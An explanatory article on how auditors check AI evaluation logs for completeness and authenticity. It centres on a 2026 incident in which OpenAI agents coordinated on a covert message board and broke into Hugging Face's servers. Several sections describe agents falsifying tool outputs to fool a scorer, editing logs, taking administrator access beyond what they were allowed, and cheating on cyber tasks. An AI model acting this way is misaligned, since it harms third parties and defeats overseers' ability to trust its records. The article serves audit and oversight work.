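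Which figure matters depends on the claim being checked. To establish which models took part in the attack, an auditor mainly needs a transcript from each agent, and a few missing hours matter little. To establish that an agent never tried to deceive a human, the auditor also needs that agent's transcript to cover every hour.

### How much a sample of 100 can show

A different sample of 100 messages would have given a slightly different result, so each share needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for shares near 0% or 100%. If *n* is the number of messages sampled, *p* is the share traced, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then the two ends of the interval are:

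(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Over many samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true share about 95% of the time. For a result of 99 out of 100, the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of 97% to 101%. The upper limit is impossible, and the lower limit is too high, which makes the log look more complete than the sample justifies.

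| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 transcripts, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| Same transcripts, OpenAI's more detailed search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| Same transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 transcripts, traced to the exact action | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
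| About 1,300 transcripts, traced at least to an agent | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |

A result of three out of 15 suggested that the early transcripts covered a minority of the attack, but it could not distinguish 10% coverage from 40%. Six out of 15 would not have established that they covered a minority, because the interval extends to 64%. OpenAI's larger sample settled the question, although its interval does not account for matches the search missed.

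For the larger set, "well over 95%" is somewhat stronger than the sample supports. If the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 would produce 99 or more matches about 4% of the time, so "over 95%" is reasonable. But if the true share were 97%, the same result would occur about 19% of the time, so the sample is too small to reliably distinguish 97% from 99%. A sample of 300 messages with three misses would have given a confidence interval of 97.1% to 99.7% and justified the published wording.

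"A bit over 90%" is a fair central estimate, but readers may take it for a minimum. The interval goes down to 86%, and if the true share were 90%, a sample of 100 would still produce 93 or more matches about one time in five. An auditor can prevent this misreading by printing the count and the interval next to the phrase.

The 30% refers to messages about the attack, whereas the later sample included messages on every subject, so it would also be wrong to say that coverage rose from 30% to 93%. The difference in subjects matters little when comparing authorship, because only one message in the later sample lacked an author.

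### The share lost to container resets

The investigators separately estimated how much activity the resets had erased. They could estimate the duration of some resets with some confidence, and they assumed that the others lasted about as long. From these durations and the times of the resets, they calculated a loss of 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents had found the board. They thought this overstated the loss of actual activity and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for this adjustment as intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check them.

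Wijk and colleagues describe the estimate as consistent with the tracing test, in which two out of 100 messages fell in periods erased by resets. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because the Wilson interval for two out of 100 runs from about 0.6% to 7%. A loss of 1% or 6% would also have been consistent with the test.

An average also doesn't show when the losses occurred. The resets came in waves, and two of the larger ones came late on 10 July and early on 11 July, the night the agents found a way into Hugging Face's servers. If an auditor's conclusion depends on a few hours, the coverage of those hours matters more than that of the whole week.

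### What the message board could miss

The board did not record everything the agents told each other. The investigators' copy covered one section of the package store, but agents also left messages in at least one other section, in the descriptive fields attached to stored files, and in the names of made-up web pages that they asked the store to fetch. Some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the copied section held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the store. This was consistent with what the investigators understood, but they did not check it carefully.

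In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff disabled 311 repositories used for message-board communication. This number gives an auditor good reason to sample from several of the repositories before accepting the estimate of 95%. It does not contradict the estimate, because most of the repositories may have held very few messages and some may date from after 13 July.

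The log might also have lost messages before OpenAI copied it. Agents sometimes tried to delete or edit entries, and the investigators found no successful attempts. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the following week, when agents gained much greater control over OpenAI's systems and could probably have deleted messages more easily.

The investigators checked one possible gap in the copy. They had worked only with the 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", out of about 20 million in that section of the store. With an OpenAI researcher, they examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication, although a random sample suggested that most were related to cheating on cyber tasks. Any auditor who filters a large log can likewise sample the entries that the filter excluded.

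A more basic limitation is that a sample of posts cannot include an agent that never posted. OpenAI's search for the larger set had a similar limitation, because it selected transcripts that mentioned the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face on its own would be absent from both, and the test could still give 99%. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously because, by subtraction, about 100 of the roughly 285 transcripts with signs of the intrusion did not turn up in the search for the board's address. Some may contain only an innocent mention of Hugging Face, and others may fall outside the dates of the search, but an auditor would want to know how many belonged to attackers.

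Missing transcripts from agents that posted very little are nearly as hard to detect, because a random sample of messages comes mostly from the agents that posted the most. Suppose 60 agents had posted one message each and all 60 transcripts were missing. Those agents would be 5% of the 1,200 on the board but would account for under 0.1% of the messages, so a sample of 100 messages would have only about a 9% chance of including any of them. An auditor who needs to know how many agents' transcripts are missing should list the names on the board and sample from that list.

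Hugging Face's logs could help auditors check for missing transcripts from agents that never used the board. OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies found that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the login credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account. An auditor could extend this matching by sampling malicious actions from Hugging Face's logs and looking for each one in the transcripts. OpenAI does not control those logs, which makes them better evidence than a second record from OpenAI.

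A sample can test coverage only for the dates it comes from. The period under investigation began on 26 June, but on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the package store, which it says erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. For the rest, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps related to the incident.

That attestation may well be correct, but agents did a lot during the missing days. According to the technical report, they spent 26 June to 4 July installing tools that let them run commands on the package store, and they shared credentials and results through an earlier message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old store's data when it took the system offline on 5 July. If the old messages are in that data, an auditor could sample from them and test those days in the same way.

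### Other ways to find missing entries

Message tracing worked in this case because the agents happened to leave a second record. Auditors can use several other tests in more ordinary audits.

**Gaps in a sequence.** If a system numbers its entries as it creates them, a jump from 118 to 120 shows that something is missing. The agents on the message board split large files into numbered pieces and sometimes stated the total. When they did, the investigators compared the total with the number of pieces they had, and the two matched in the vast majority of cases. Some mismatches came from misread numbers, and in others the agent seemed to have stopped before sending the whole file. A gap therefore needs an explanation, but it does not prove that the log lost anything.

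The numbers reveal missing logs only if the system assigns them before anything can go missing. In the cyberattack example, if the harness numbers each run at the start, 20 of the 220 numbers will be missing from the folder. If staff instead number the files when they export them, the folder will run from 1 to 200 with no gaps. Numbering also won't reveal entries missing from the end of a sequence unless the auditor knows what the last number should be.

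**Regular signals.** A logging system can write a short entry every minute, so that a missing entry shows when it was not working. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the agents set up a similar process so that they could tell when resets happened. It posted regular updates to the board, and the updates stopped when there was a reset. Regular signals reveal a complete outage, but they would miss a fault that drops only very large transcripts, because the system would still send the signals on time.

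**Reconciliation with bills or computing records.** Computing costs money even if the log of the work is missing, so auditors can compare the logs with bills and scheduler records. Suppose the 200 transcripts contain 400 million tokens, but the bill covers 520 million and the scheduler shows 20 additional runs. The missing runs then averaged 6 million tokens each, three times the average for the runs in the folder. Without reading the missing runs, the auditor has learned that they were unusually long, and such runs are often the most important.

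Bills and transcripts rarely agree exactly, because a bill may include failed requests or the work of an AI scorer. The auditor should first compare the two for some runs with transcripts known to be complete, to learn the normal difference before treating a larger one as suspicious. Totals can match by chance if duplicates in the log offset missing runs, so matching individual runs is safer. A bill from an outside cloud provider is preferable to the developer's own usage figures, because the same fault is less likely to affect both the bill and the log.

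**Planted events.** The auditor can carry out harmless actions, keep a private list of them, and check whether they appear in the log that the developer later supplies. An auditor might start 60 test runs in which an agent opens a file with a unique name, for example. If all 60 appear, the true rate of loss for events of that kind is probably below 5%. (When nothing is missing, dividing three by the number of planted events gives a good approximation to the upper 95% limit.)

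The planted events have to resemble the events that matter. A storage system that drops only large files would still keep every one of sixty short runs, so some of the test runs should be very long. The people who prepare the log should not know which runs are planted, or they may take special care to include them. Because the method tests the logging system as it is now, it suits embedded evaluators better than investigators who arrive after an incident. A clean result in August would be only indirect evidence about July's logs, and very weak evidence if the developer had repaired the system in between.

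**Capture-recapture.** Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. An auditor can treat two incomplete lists of the same events in the same way. Suppose a network monitor flags 80 runs in which an agent tried to reach the internet, staff who read transcripts find 60 such runs, and 40 runs appear on both lists. The staff found half of the runs that the monitor flagged. If they found half of all such runs, the total is 120. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

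*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 80 × 60 / 40 = 120

The two lists together contain 100 different runs, so about 20 runs are on neither. Tracing messages to transcripts estimates only the share of one list that appears in another, whereas capture-recapture also estimates the total number of runs, including those on neither list.

The method assumes that a run's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other. AI logs often violate this assumption because conspicuous runs are more likely to appear on both lists. Suppose there were 200 such runs, half of them noisy and half quiet. The monitor flags 70 noisy runs and 10 quiet ones, and the staff find 54 noisy runs and six quiet ones. Even if the monitor and the staff work separately, about 38 runs will appear on both lists, and the formula will give a total of about 125 instead of 200. Almost all of the missing runs will be quiet,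 and they may include any agent that was trying to avoid notice.

The formula can also give too high a total when the two lists cover partly different things. OpenAI's two sets of transcripts had about 285 and 1,196 members, with about 180 in common. The formula would give a total of about 1,900, which is 600 more than the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the two sets combined. This doesn't show that 600 transcripts were missing, because one search looked for signs of the intrusion and the other for use of the message board, and about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never joined the attack. The estimate is also very sensitive to rounding, because the overlap is calculated from the approximate figure of 1,300. If the exact number were 1,250, the formula would give about 1,500, and if it were 1,350, about 2,600.

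## How auditors test whether logs are authentic

Suppose the auditor in the cyberattack example recovers the 20 missing transcripts and now has all 220. The success rate still depends on what they contain. A transcript can be wrong because something false went into it during the run, or because a person or program changed it later. Comparing it with an earlier copy will expose any change made since that copy, but both copies will contain anything that was false from the start.

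An auditor can ask four questions about any record:

1. What wrote it?
2. Where was it stored?
3. Who or what could have changed it?
4. Does a record that somebody else kept match it?

The table answers them for four records from the Hugging Face incident, using the reports by Wijk and colleagues and by OpenAI.

| Record | What wrote it | Where it was stored | Who or what could have changed it | What an auditor can compare it with |
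|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log files inside the agents' containers | Software in the container | The container | The agents, easily | The transcripts |
| The agents' transcripts | A separate logging mechanism | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI staff; possibly agents that broke into those systems | The message board; Hugging Face's logs |
| The copy of the message board | The shared package store, on the agents' instructions | The store itself, until 20 July | OpenAI staff; agents with administrator access | Transcripts of agents that wrote or read the messages |
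| Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack | Hugging Face staff, from several logs | Hugging Face's systems and an outside sandbox | Hugging Face staff; possibly the agents, which controlled parts of both | OpenAI's transcripts |

The auditor also needs the chain of custody, a list of everyone who held the record between its creation and the report's publication. OpenAI's logging mechanism recorded the transcripts, its staff searched for the relevant ones, and the investigators then analysed them on OpenAI's premises.

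Auditors can also lose track of where their evidence came from. After leaving the premises, Wijk and colleagues could no longer tell which agent had written one of the passages they quoted. They pieced together another message from two fragments and were not fully confident they had it right. They disclosed both problems in footnotes. An auditor can prevent such problems by noting the file and position of every quotation before leaving the building.

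### Falsified tool outputs

Agents often edited the log files in their own containers. This did not affect the transcripts, because a different mechanism recorded them, and many agents knew this. A log on a system the agent cannot access is stronger evidence, because the agent would have to break into that system to change it, and the log may well record the attempt.

A log can contain false information even if the agent cannot edit it. When an agent runs a command, the transcript records the command and its output. Some agents found ways to falsify that output. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the transcript accurately recorded the false output.

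Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. The true number is probably higher, because their AI classifier missed some cases. All the falsifications they saw were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but a false output would mislead a human auditor just as well.

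The investigators also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They argue that undetectable tampering would require much more skill than these tests did, so they would expect to see some attempts of intermediate skill. This argument is reasonable, especially because the agents shared their techniques openly on the message board. But the investigators did not search the board thoroughly for reports of success, and they accept that sufficiently skilled tampering might not be detectable from a transcript.

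A better test is to look for a command's effects outside the transcript. One agent tested a technique for falsifying output on a command that should have created a file. The transcript showed a false output, but the file did not exist. An auditor can check important commands by looking for the file, message or network request that each should have produced.

The investigators' message tracing is also a test of this kind. The 93 messages they matched to an exact command are good evidence that those commands ran. The method does not work for commands that only read or calculate something, because these may leave no trace outside the transcript.

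Auditors can also compare the outputs with the agent's written reasoning. The investigators looked for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. Several agents that falsified an output commented in their reasoning that the falsification had worked. The preparations for the most advanced technique appear in the transcripts, so an auditor can find where an agent's outputs become doubtful and still rely on the earlier ones.

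### A copy made after agents had gained control

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the end of the period under investigation. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the package store that held the board. OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents ran their own code on the store and obtained the key it used to sign administrator passes. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found that key among files left in the store and used it to regain access.

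Wijk and colleagues warn that changes on 19 July could have affected their copy. Their analysis also found that agents had obtained administrator credentials by 13 July, so the agents had about a week in which they could have deleted or rewritten messages. The investigators think the agents probably changed little, partly because they had little reason to. That is plausible, but the investigators would not have had to rely on this argument if they had used a copy from 12 July.

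In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff responded to the emergency by disabling the repositories used for messages and removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. These steps were sensible, but an auditor would also want to know whether OpenAI made the copy before or after them.

Auditors can use the transcripts to test the copy. If an agent read a message on 10 July, its transcript should contain the text as it stood that day. An auditor can sample such readings and look up each message in the copy from 20 July. A missing or different message would suggest a change between the two dates. The investigators matched many messages with the agents that wrote and read them to sort the messages by subject, and could have used those matches for this test too.

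Even an unaltered message may carry the wrong name. The board did not verify names, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to use digital signatures. Each agent posted a public key under its name and added to each message a signature that only the holder of the matching private key could produce. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board.

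A valid signature showed that a message came from the same source as earlier messages signed with that key, but not who had originally posted the key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The transcripts were better evidence of authorship. Wijk and colleagues were initially unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author and found that the names were usually reliable.

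### An attestation compared with a test

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence of redaction. Reading the transcripts is a weak test for redaction, because a careful editor can remove an exchange without leaving a visible gap.

An attestation depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever makes it. A manager may say in good faith that nobody edited the files, without knowing that an export program shortened them. An attestation is not a test, because it produces no result that could have come out differently if the files had been altered. To test the files, the investigators could have picked 20 transcripts at random, watched staff retrieve the originals from storage, and compared them with the versions they had received.

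OpenAI's statement still has some value, because a company that makes a false statement to an auditor risks its reputation, and a specific statement is easier to disprove later than a vague assurance. But auditors have to read the wording closely. Many transcripts had lost material in container resets or ended too early, yet OpenAI could accurately call all of them "unredacted". A more useful attestation would specify which files it covers, who checked them and how, and any automatic processing between the original log and the supplied copy.

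### Confirmation from outside parties

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, and OpenAI does not control Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own models until four days later, so its account could not have influenced that attribution.

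Hugging Face published much more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It reconstructed them from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox and matched them with logs from its own platform.

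This fits the evidence from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that agents took over the outside sandbox on the morning of 9 July and lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. A companion page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows activity spiking on the third day, 11 July, when traffic on the agents' message board also peaked.

The same four questions apply to Hugging Face's evidence. The records of many of the actions came from logs on the outside sandbox, where OpenAI says an agent had obtained full control of the customer's container. Agents also had full control of at least one of Hugging Face's own production machines. Some logs were therefore within their reach, though this does not mean that they altered any there. The two companies had been in contact for a week by 27 July, so the detailed timeline is less independent than the first disclosure.

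A third set of records supports some of the times. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a team that monitors online threats, describes two public repositories where agents stored files. The team's platform catalogued 544 objects, the first uploaded at about 17:02 UTC on 11 July and the last at about 01:39 the next morning. In the investigators' account, agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July, and a large fraction of the agents stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July. The uploads began about an hour after the first event and ended within minutes of the second. The uploads may have stopped for some other reason, and the two repositories held only a small part of the campaign's material. But neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face produced the upload times, so the match is good evidence that the clock in OpenAI's records was roughly right.

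### Checking reconstructed times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within its limits on time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues needed these times to put the actions of more than a thousand agents in order, so they estimated them.

They began by finding places where an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They then assumed that the steps between two such places took equal amounts of time. If steps *a* and *b* have known times *t*ₐ and *t*_b, the estimate for a step *k* between them is:

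*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

Suppose step 100 happened at 10:00 and step 140 at 10:20. The formula puts step 110 at 10:05. But if step 103 was a command that took 15 minutes, step 110 happened at about 10:16.

The investigators tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times, estimating it from the times around it, and measuring the error. The median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of the estimates were off by less than a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the fifth worst by about 20 minutes.

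These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the test could only use steps with a known time, and those tend to cluster. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 steps, with 60 known times in the first 100 steps and only two in the other 900. Almost all the test cases will come from the first 100 steps, where another known time is always close by, so errors in the other 900 will hardly affect the result. The test also required a known time on each side of the step, so it did not measure errors near the start or end of a transcript, where the investigators had to extrapolate or rely on the approximate start and end times.

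The investigators acknowledge this bias and say some estimates may be off by hours. A harder test would hide all the known times in a long stretch at once, so the gaps in the test resembled the real gaps. Readers could also better judge which estimates to trust if the investigators reported the error separately for short and long gaps.

The investigators also chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the true times. For ten of these, the agent had learned the time, and the investigators' times were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten times were estimated from the formula and were accurate to within a few minutes. This check included ordinary steps that the larger test could not use, but it covered only ten estimates. If a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. The check also depends on OpenAI's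 own clock records being sound, because OpenAI supplied the true times.

These errors matter more for some conclusions than for others. An error of five minutes would not change the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack over several hours on 11 July, but the order in which agents invented their falsification techniques is less certain. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. The investigators think the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not tampered with anything.

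### Tamper-evident logs

Most of the checks described so far rely on other records that happened to survive. A developer can make later checks much easier by designing the log so that auditors can detect any change to it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

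**Hash chains.** In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together, then:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The first hash, *h*₁, combines the first entry with an agreed starting value. The second combines *h*₁ with the second entry, and so on. If someone later alters entry 57, *h*₅₇ and every hash after it change.

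Suppose the harness in the cyberattack example adds all 220 transcripts to a chain as the runs finish and sends the final hash, *h*₂₂₀, to the auditor. If the storage system then loses 20 of them, the remaining 200 will not reproduce that hash. The auditor must hold the hash independently, because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry, recalculate every later hash, and present a chain that looks valid.

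Checking one entry against the end of a hash chain is slow for a large log because the auditor must work through every later step. A Merkle tree is faster. The system hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this pairing until one hash remains, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the developer supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the root. The number of hashes needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up. The message board copy contained 1,200,597 entries, so the proof needs 21 hashes. With the common SHA-256 function, which produces 32-byte hashes, they take up 672 bytes.

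The auditor can check the entry without seeing the rest of the log. A developer that wants to protect trade secrets could therefore give an auditor the root at the start, release selected transcripts later, and prove that each one was unaltered. The proof would not show that the selection was representative.

**Outside timestamps.** The developer can send each root to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The signed result proves that the log existed in that form by the stated time. A root kept only on the developer's own systems proves little, because somebody could replace it along with the log.

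Suppose OpenAI had logged every change to its package store in a Merkle tree and sent the root to an outside service every hour from 8 July. When agents gained administrator access on 13 July, they could have altered at most the last hour's entries without creating a mismatch with a stored root they could not change. An auditor could then have relied on the log for the days of the attack, even if OpenAI had copied it on 20 July.

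Chains, trees and timestamps prove only that a record has not changed since the system stored its hash. They would not have exposed any of the falsified tool outputs, because the false text was already in the transcript when the system would have calculated the hash. They also do not reveal events that the log never recorded. An auditor who receives a valid proof should therefore ask how soon after each event the system calculates the hash, and what could interfere before then.

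### Attested execution

Secure hardware can provide evidence of how a test result was produced. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or change. The chip can also sign a statement about which software it loaded, which security engineers call remote attestation. This statement can be checked cryptographically, unlike the written attestations that developers give auditors.

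Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such hardware to run a safety test when the developer will not reveal its model and the auditor will not reveal the test questions. Their design works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both, which the developer and the auditor check.
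2. The developer encrypts the model with a key that only the enclave can recover, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates the hashes of the model, code and questions, and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that links these hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When customers later use the model in another enclave, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

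The last step checks that the public gets the same model the auditors tested, which auditors normally have to assume. The design would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

The prototype is far from handling a frontier model. It ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in compressed form on an ordinary processor. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The paper attributes the gap to the compression and a difference in context size. A signed result for a compressed model may therefore be a poor estimate of the full model's performance.

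Cost is another obstacle. According to the paper's price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches its figures for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. But when they wrote, such an enclave could not span several processors, and the largest models need more than one.

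Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from different makers would let readers choose which one to trust. It would also give an attacker more targets, because a single compromised enclave could leak the model or the test questions.

Even a perfect enclave guarantees only that the stated code ran on the stated model and produced the stated result. In this design only the overall result leaves the enclave, so an auditor could not check the transcripts for faults afterwards. If the network tool in the cyberattack example were broken on ten of the 50 tasks, the chip would still produce a valid signature for the 12% success rate.

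## How auditors test the harness and the scorer

Even with a complete and authentic record of the cyberattack test, the 12% would be wrong if the network tool was broken or the scorer rejected correct answers. An auditor can look for such faults in six steps:

1. Fix the versions of the model, the code, the prompts and the tasks, and the limits on time and computing.
2. Feed the harness answers of known quality. Reference solutions should pass, and empty or wrong answers should fail.
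3. Mark the stored answers again with a separate scorer.
4. Read a sample of the passes and a sample of the failures.
5. Run part of the test again.
6. Change the harness and see how far the result moves.

The first four steps take little compute because they need no new runs of the model. Auditors should also do them before any reruns, because a changed score is hard to interpret while the scorer may still be faulty.

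### Fixing what is under test

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models), when they attacked Hugging Face. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built its 898 tasks from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and asks for a working attack. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a hidden string called a flag, which it should be able to reach only by running code with privileges it is not supposed to have. Another AI agent, the judge, then reads the transcript to check that the attack used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

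The paper contains four different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| What counted as success, and under which settings | Tasks solved | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag retrieved, with software defences and OpenAI's safety filters off | 210 | 23.4% |
| Flag retrieved and judge satisfied, same settings | 120 | 13.4% |
| Flag retrieved and judge satisfied, with standard software defences on | 21 | 2.3% |
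| OpenAI's default safety filters on | 0 | 0% |

The 21 comes from rerunning only the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved, so it might have solved a few more in a full run with the defences on. Even so, without the settings, "GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym" could mean anything from 0% to 23%.

Comparisons between models need the same care. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, the most of any model, but it alone received an extra file of instructions. The time limit also affects models differently. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding new solutions, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had found nearly all its solutions within 30 minutes.

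Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes much of what an auditor would want on record for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the limit of one million tokens, the point at which the model has to submit an answer (660,000 tokens), the 30-second limit on running code, and the version numbers of eight software libraries. An auditor can store a hash of each such file to detect later changes. Checking that the model hasn't changed is harder. The developer can supply a hash of the model, but an auditor who can't compute it independently has to rely on the developer's statement that it is correct.

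### Answers that should pass and answers that should fail

In the cyberattack example, the auditor could write a script that carries out a known solution to each of the 50 tasks, then run it through the harness in place of the model. The known solution would also fail on the ten tasks with the broken network tool, which would show that the model was not at fault. To test the scorer, the auditor would then submit an empty answer, a wrong answer in the right format, and a correct answer with a stray full stop. If the scorer rejected the correct answer, the auditor would have found the fault that marked ten successes as failures.

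A scorer can pass the reference solution and still fail other correct solutions. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code and writes a fix, which the harness checks with tests the model can't see. Those tests come from the same change as the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. The project's fix passes and an empty answer fails, as they should, but a correct fix that doesn't use this name also fails. To catch this, the auditor needs a second correct solution from a programmer who has read only the task description.

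Some benchmarks have no full set of reference solutions. Wang and colleagues have working attacks for some ExploitGym tasks but not all, because such attacks are extremely hard to write, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. An advantage of missing solutions is that models are less likely to have seen them in training. But when every model fails a task, the auditor cannot tell whether the task is very hard or impossible.

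### How scorer errors change a pass rate

A scorer can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Let *t* be the true success rate, *b* the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and *a* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

observed pass rate = *t*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the scorer rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The observed success rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.63 + 0.015 = 0.645, which is 5.5 percentage points below the true rate.

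The same scorer would exaggerate a low success rate. If the true rate were 2%, the measured rate would be 6.7%, because almost all the answers are wrong and the scorer marks 5% of the wrong ones as correct. The two errors cancel when *t* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is one third here. Dangerous abilities often have low success rates, so an auditor who tests for them should check especially carefully for wrong answers marked as correct.

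An auditor who knows both error rates can work backwards:

*t* = (observed pass rate − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

An auditor can estimate the true rate more directly by reading samples of passes and failures. If 700 of 1,000 answers were correct, this scorer would pass 645, including 15 wrong ones, and fail 355, including 70 correct ones. An auditor who read 100 of each would find about two wrong answers among the passes and about 20 correct ones among the failures. Adding 98% of the passes to 20% of the failures gives a true rate of about 70% again. An auditor who read only the passes, perhaps because successful attacks look more worrying, would miss most of the scorer's errors.

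Wang and colleagues measured the errors of their AI judges against human labels. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of transcripts in which the agent had retrieved the flag. They agreed on 58, and in 30 of these the agent had used the intended flaw. In the other 28 it had not. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Its *a* was therefore 2 in 28, or about 7%, and its *b* was 0 in 30.

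Both judges marked most of the runs in the paper, and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge marked Claude Mythos Preview's runs. It accepted 157 of the 226 that retrieved a flag (69.5%), which the formula corrects to about 67%, or 152 tasks. The error rate comes from a small sample, with two errors in 28. Its 95% Wilson interval is 2% to 23%, so the corrected count could plausibly be anywhere from 137 to 156. Mythos Preview stays ahead of GPT-5.5's 120 across that range, and any genuine successes that the judge rejected would widen the lead.

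A second scorer is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. The two judges worked from the same prompt and materials, so they could both be wrong about some of the 294 runs, out of 313, on which they agreed. GPT-5.5 also judged its own runs along with those of competing models, so an auditor might want human labels for enough GPT-5.5 runs to check whether it judged them leniently.

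### What engineers found in two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and it was meant to be a version of SWE-bench without faulty tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the 500, which it had chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

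The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution, like the function name above. In 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because they were the most likely to have tests that reject correct answers. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the overall share would be about 16%. But some of them probably have tests that accept wrong answers. OpenAI would not have selected those problems for the audit, because o3 would have passed them consistently.

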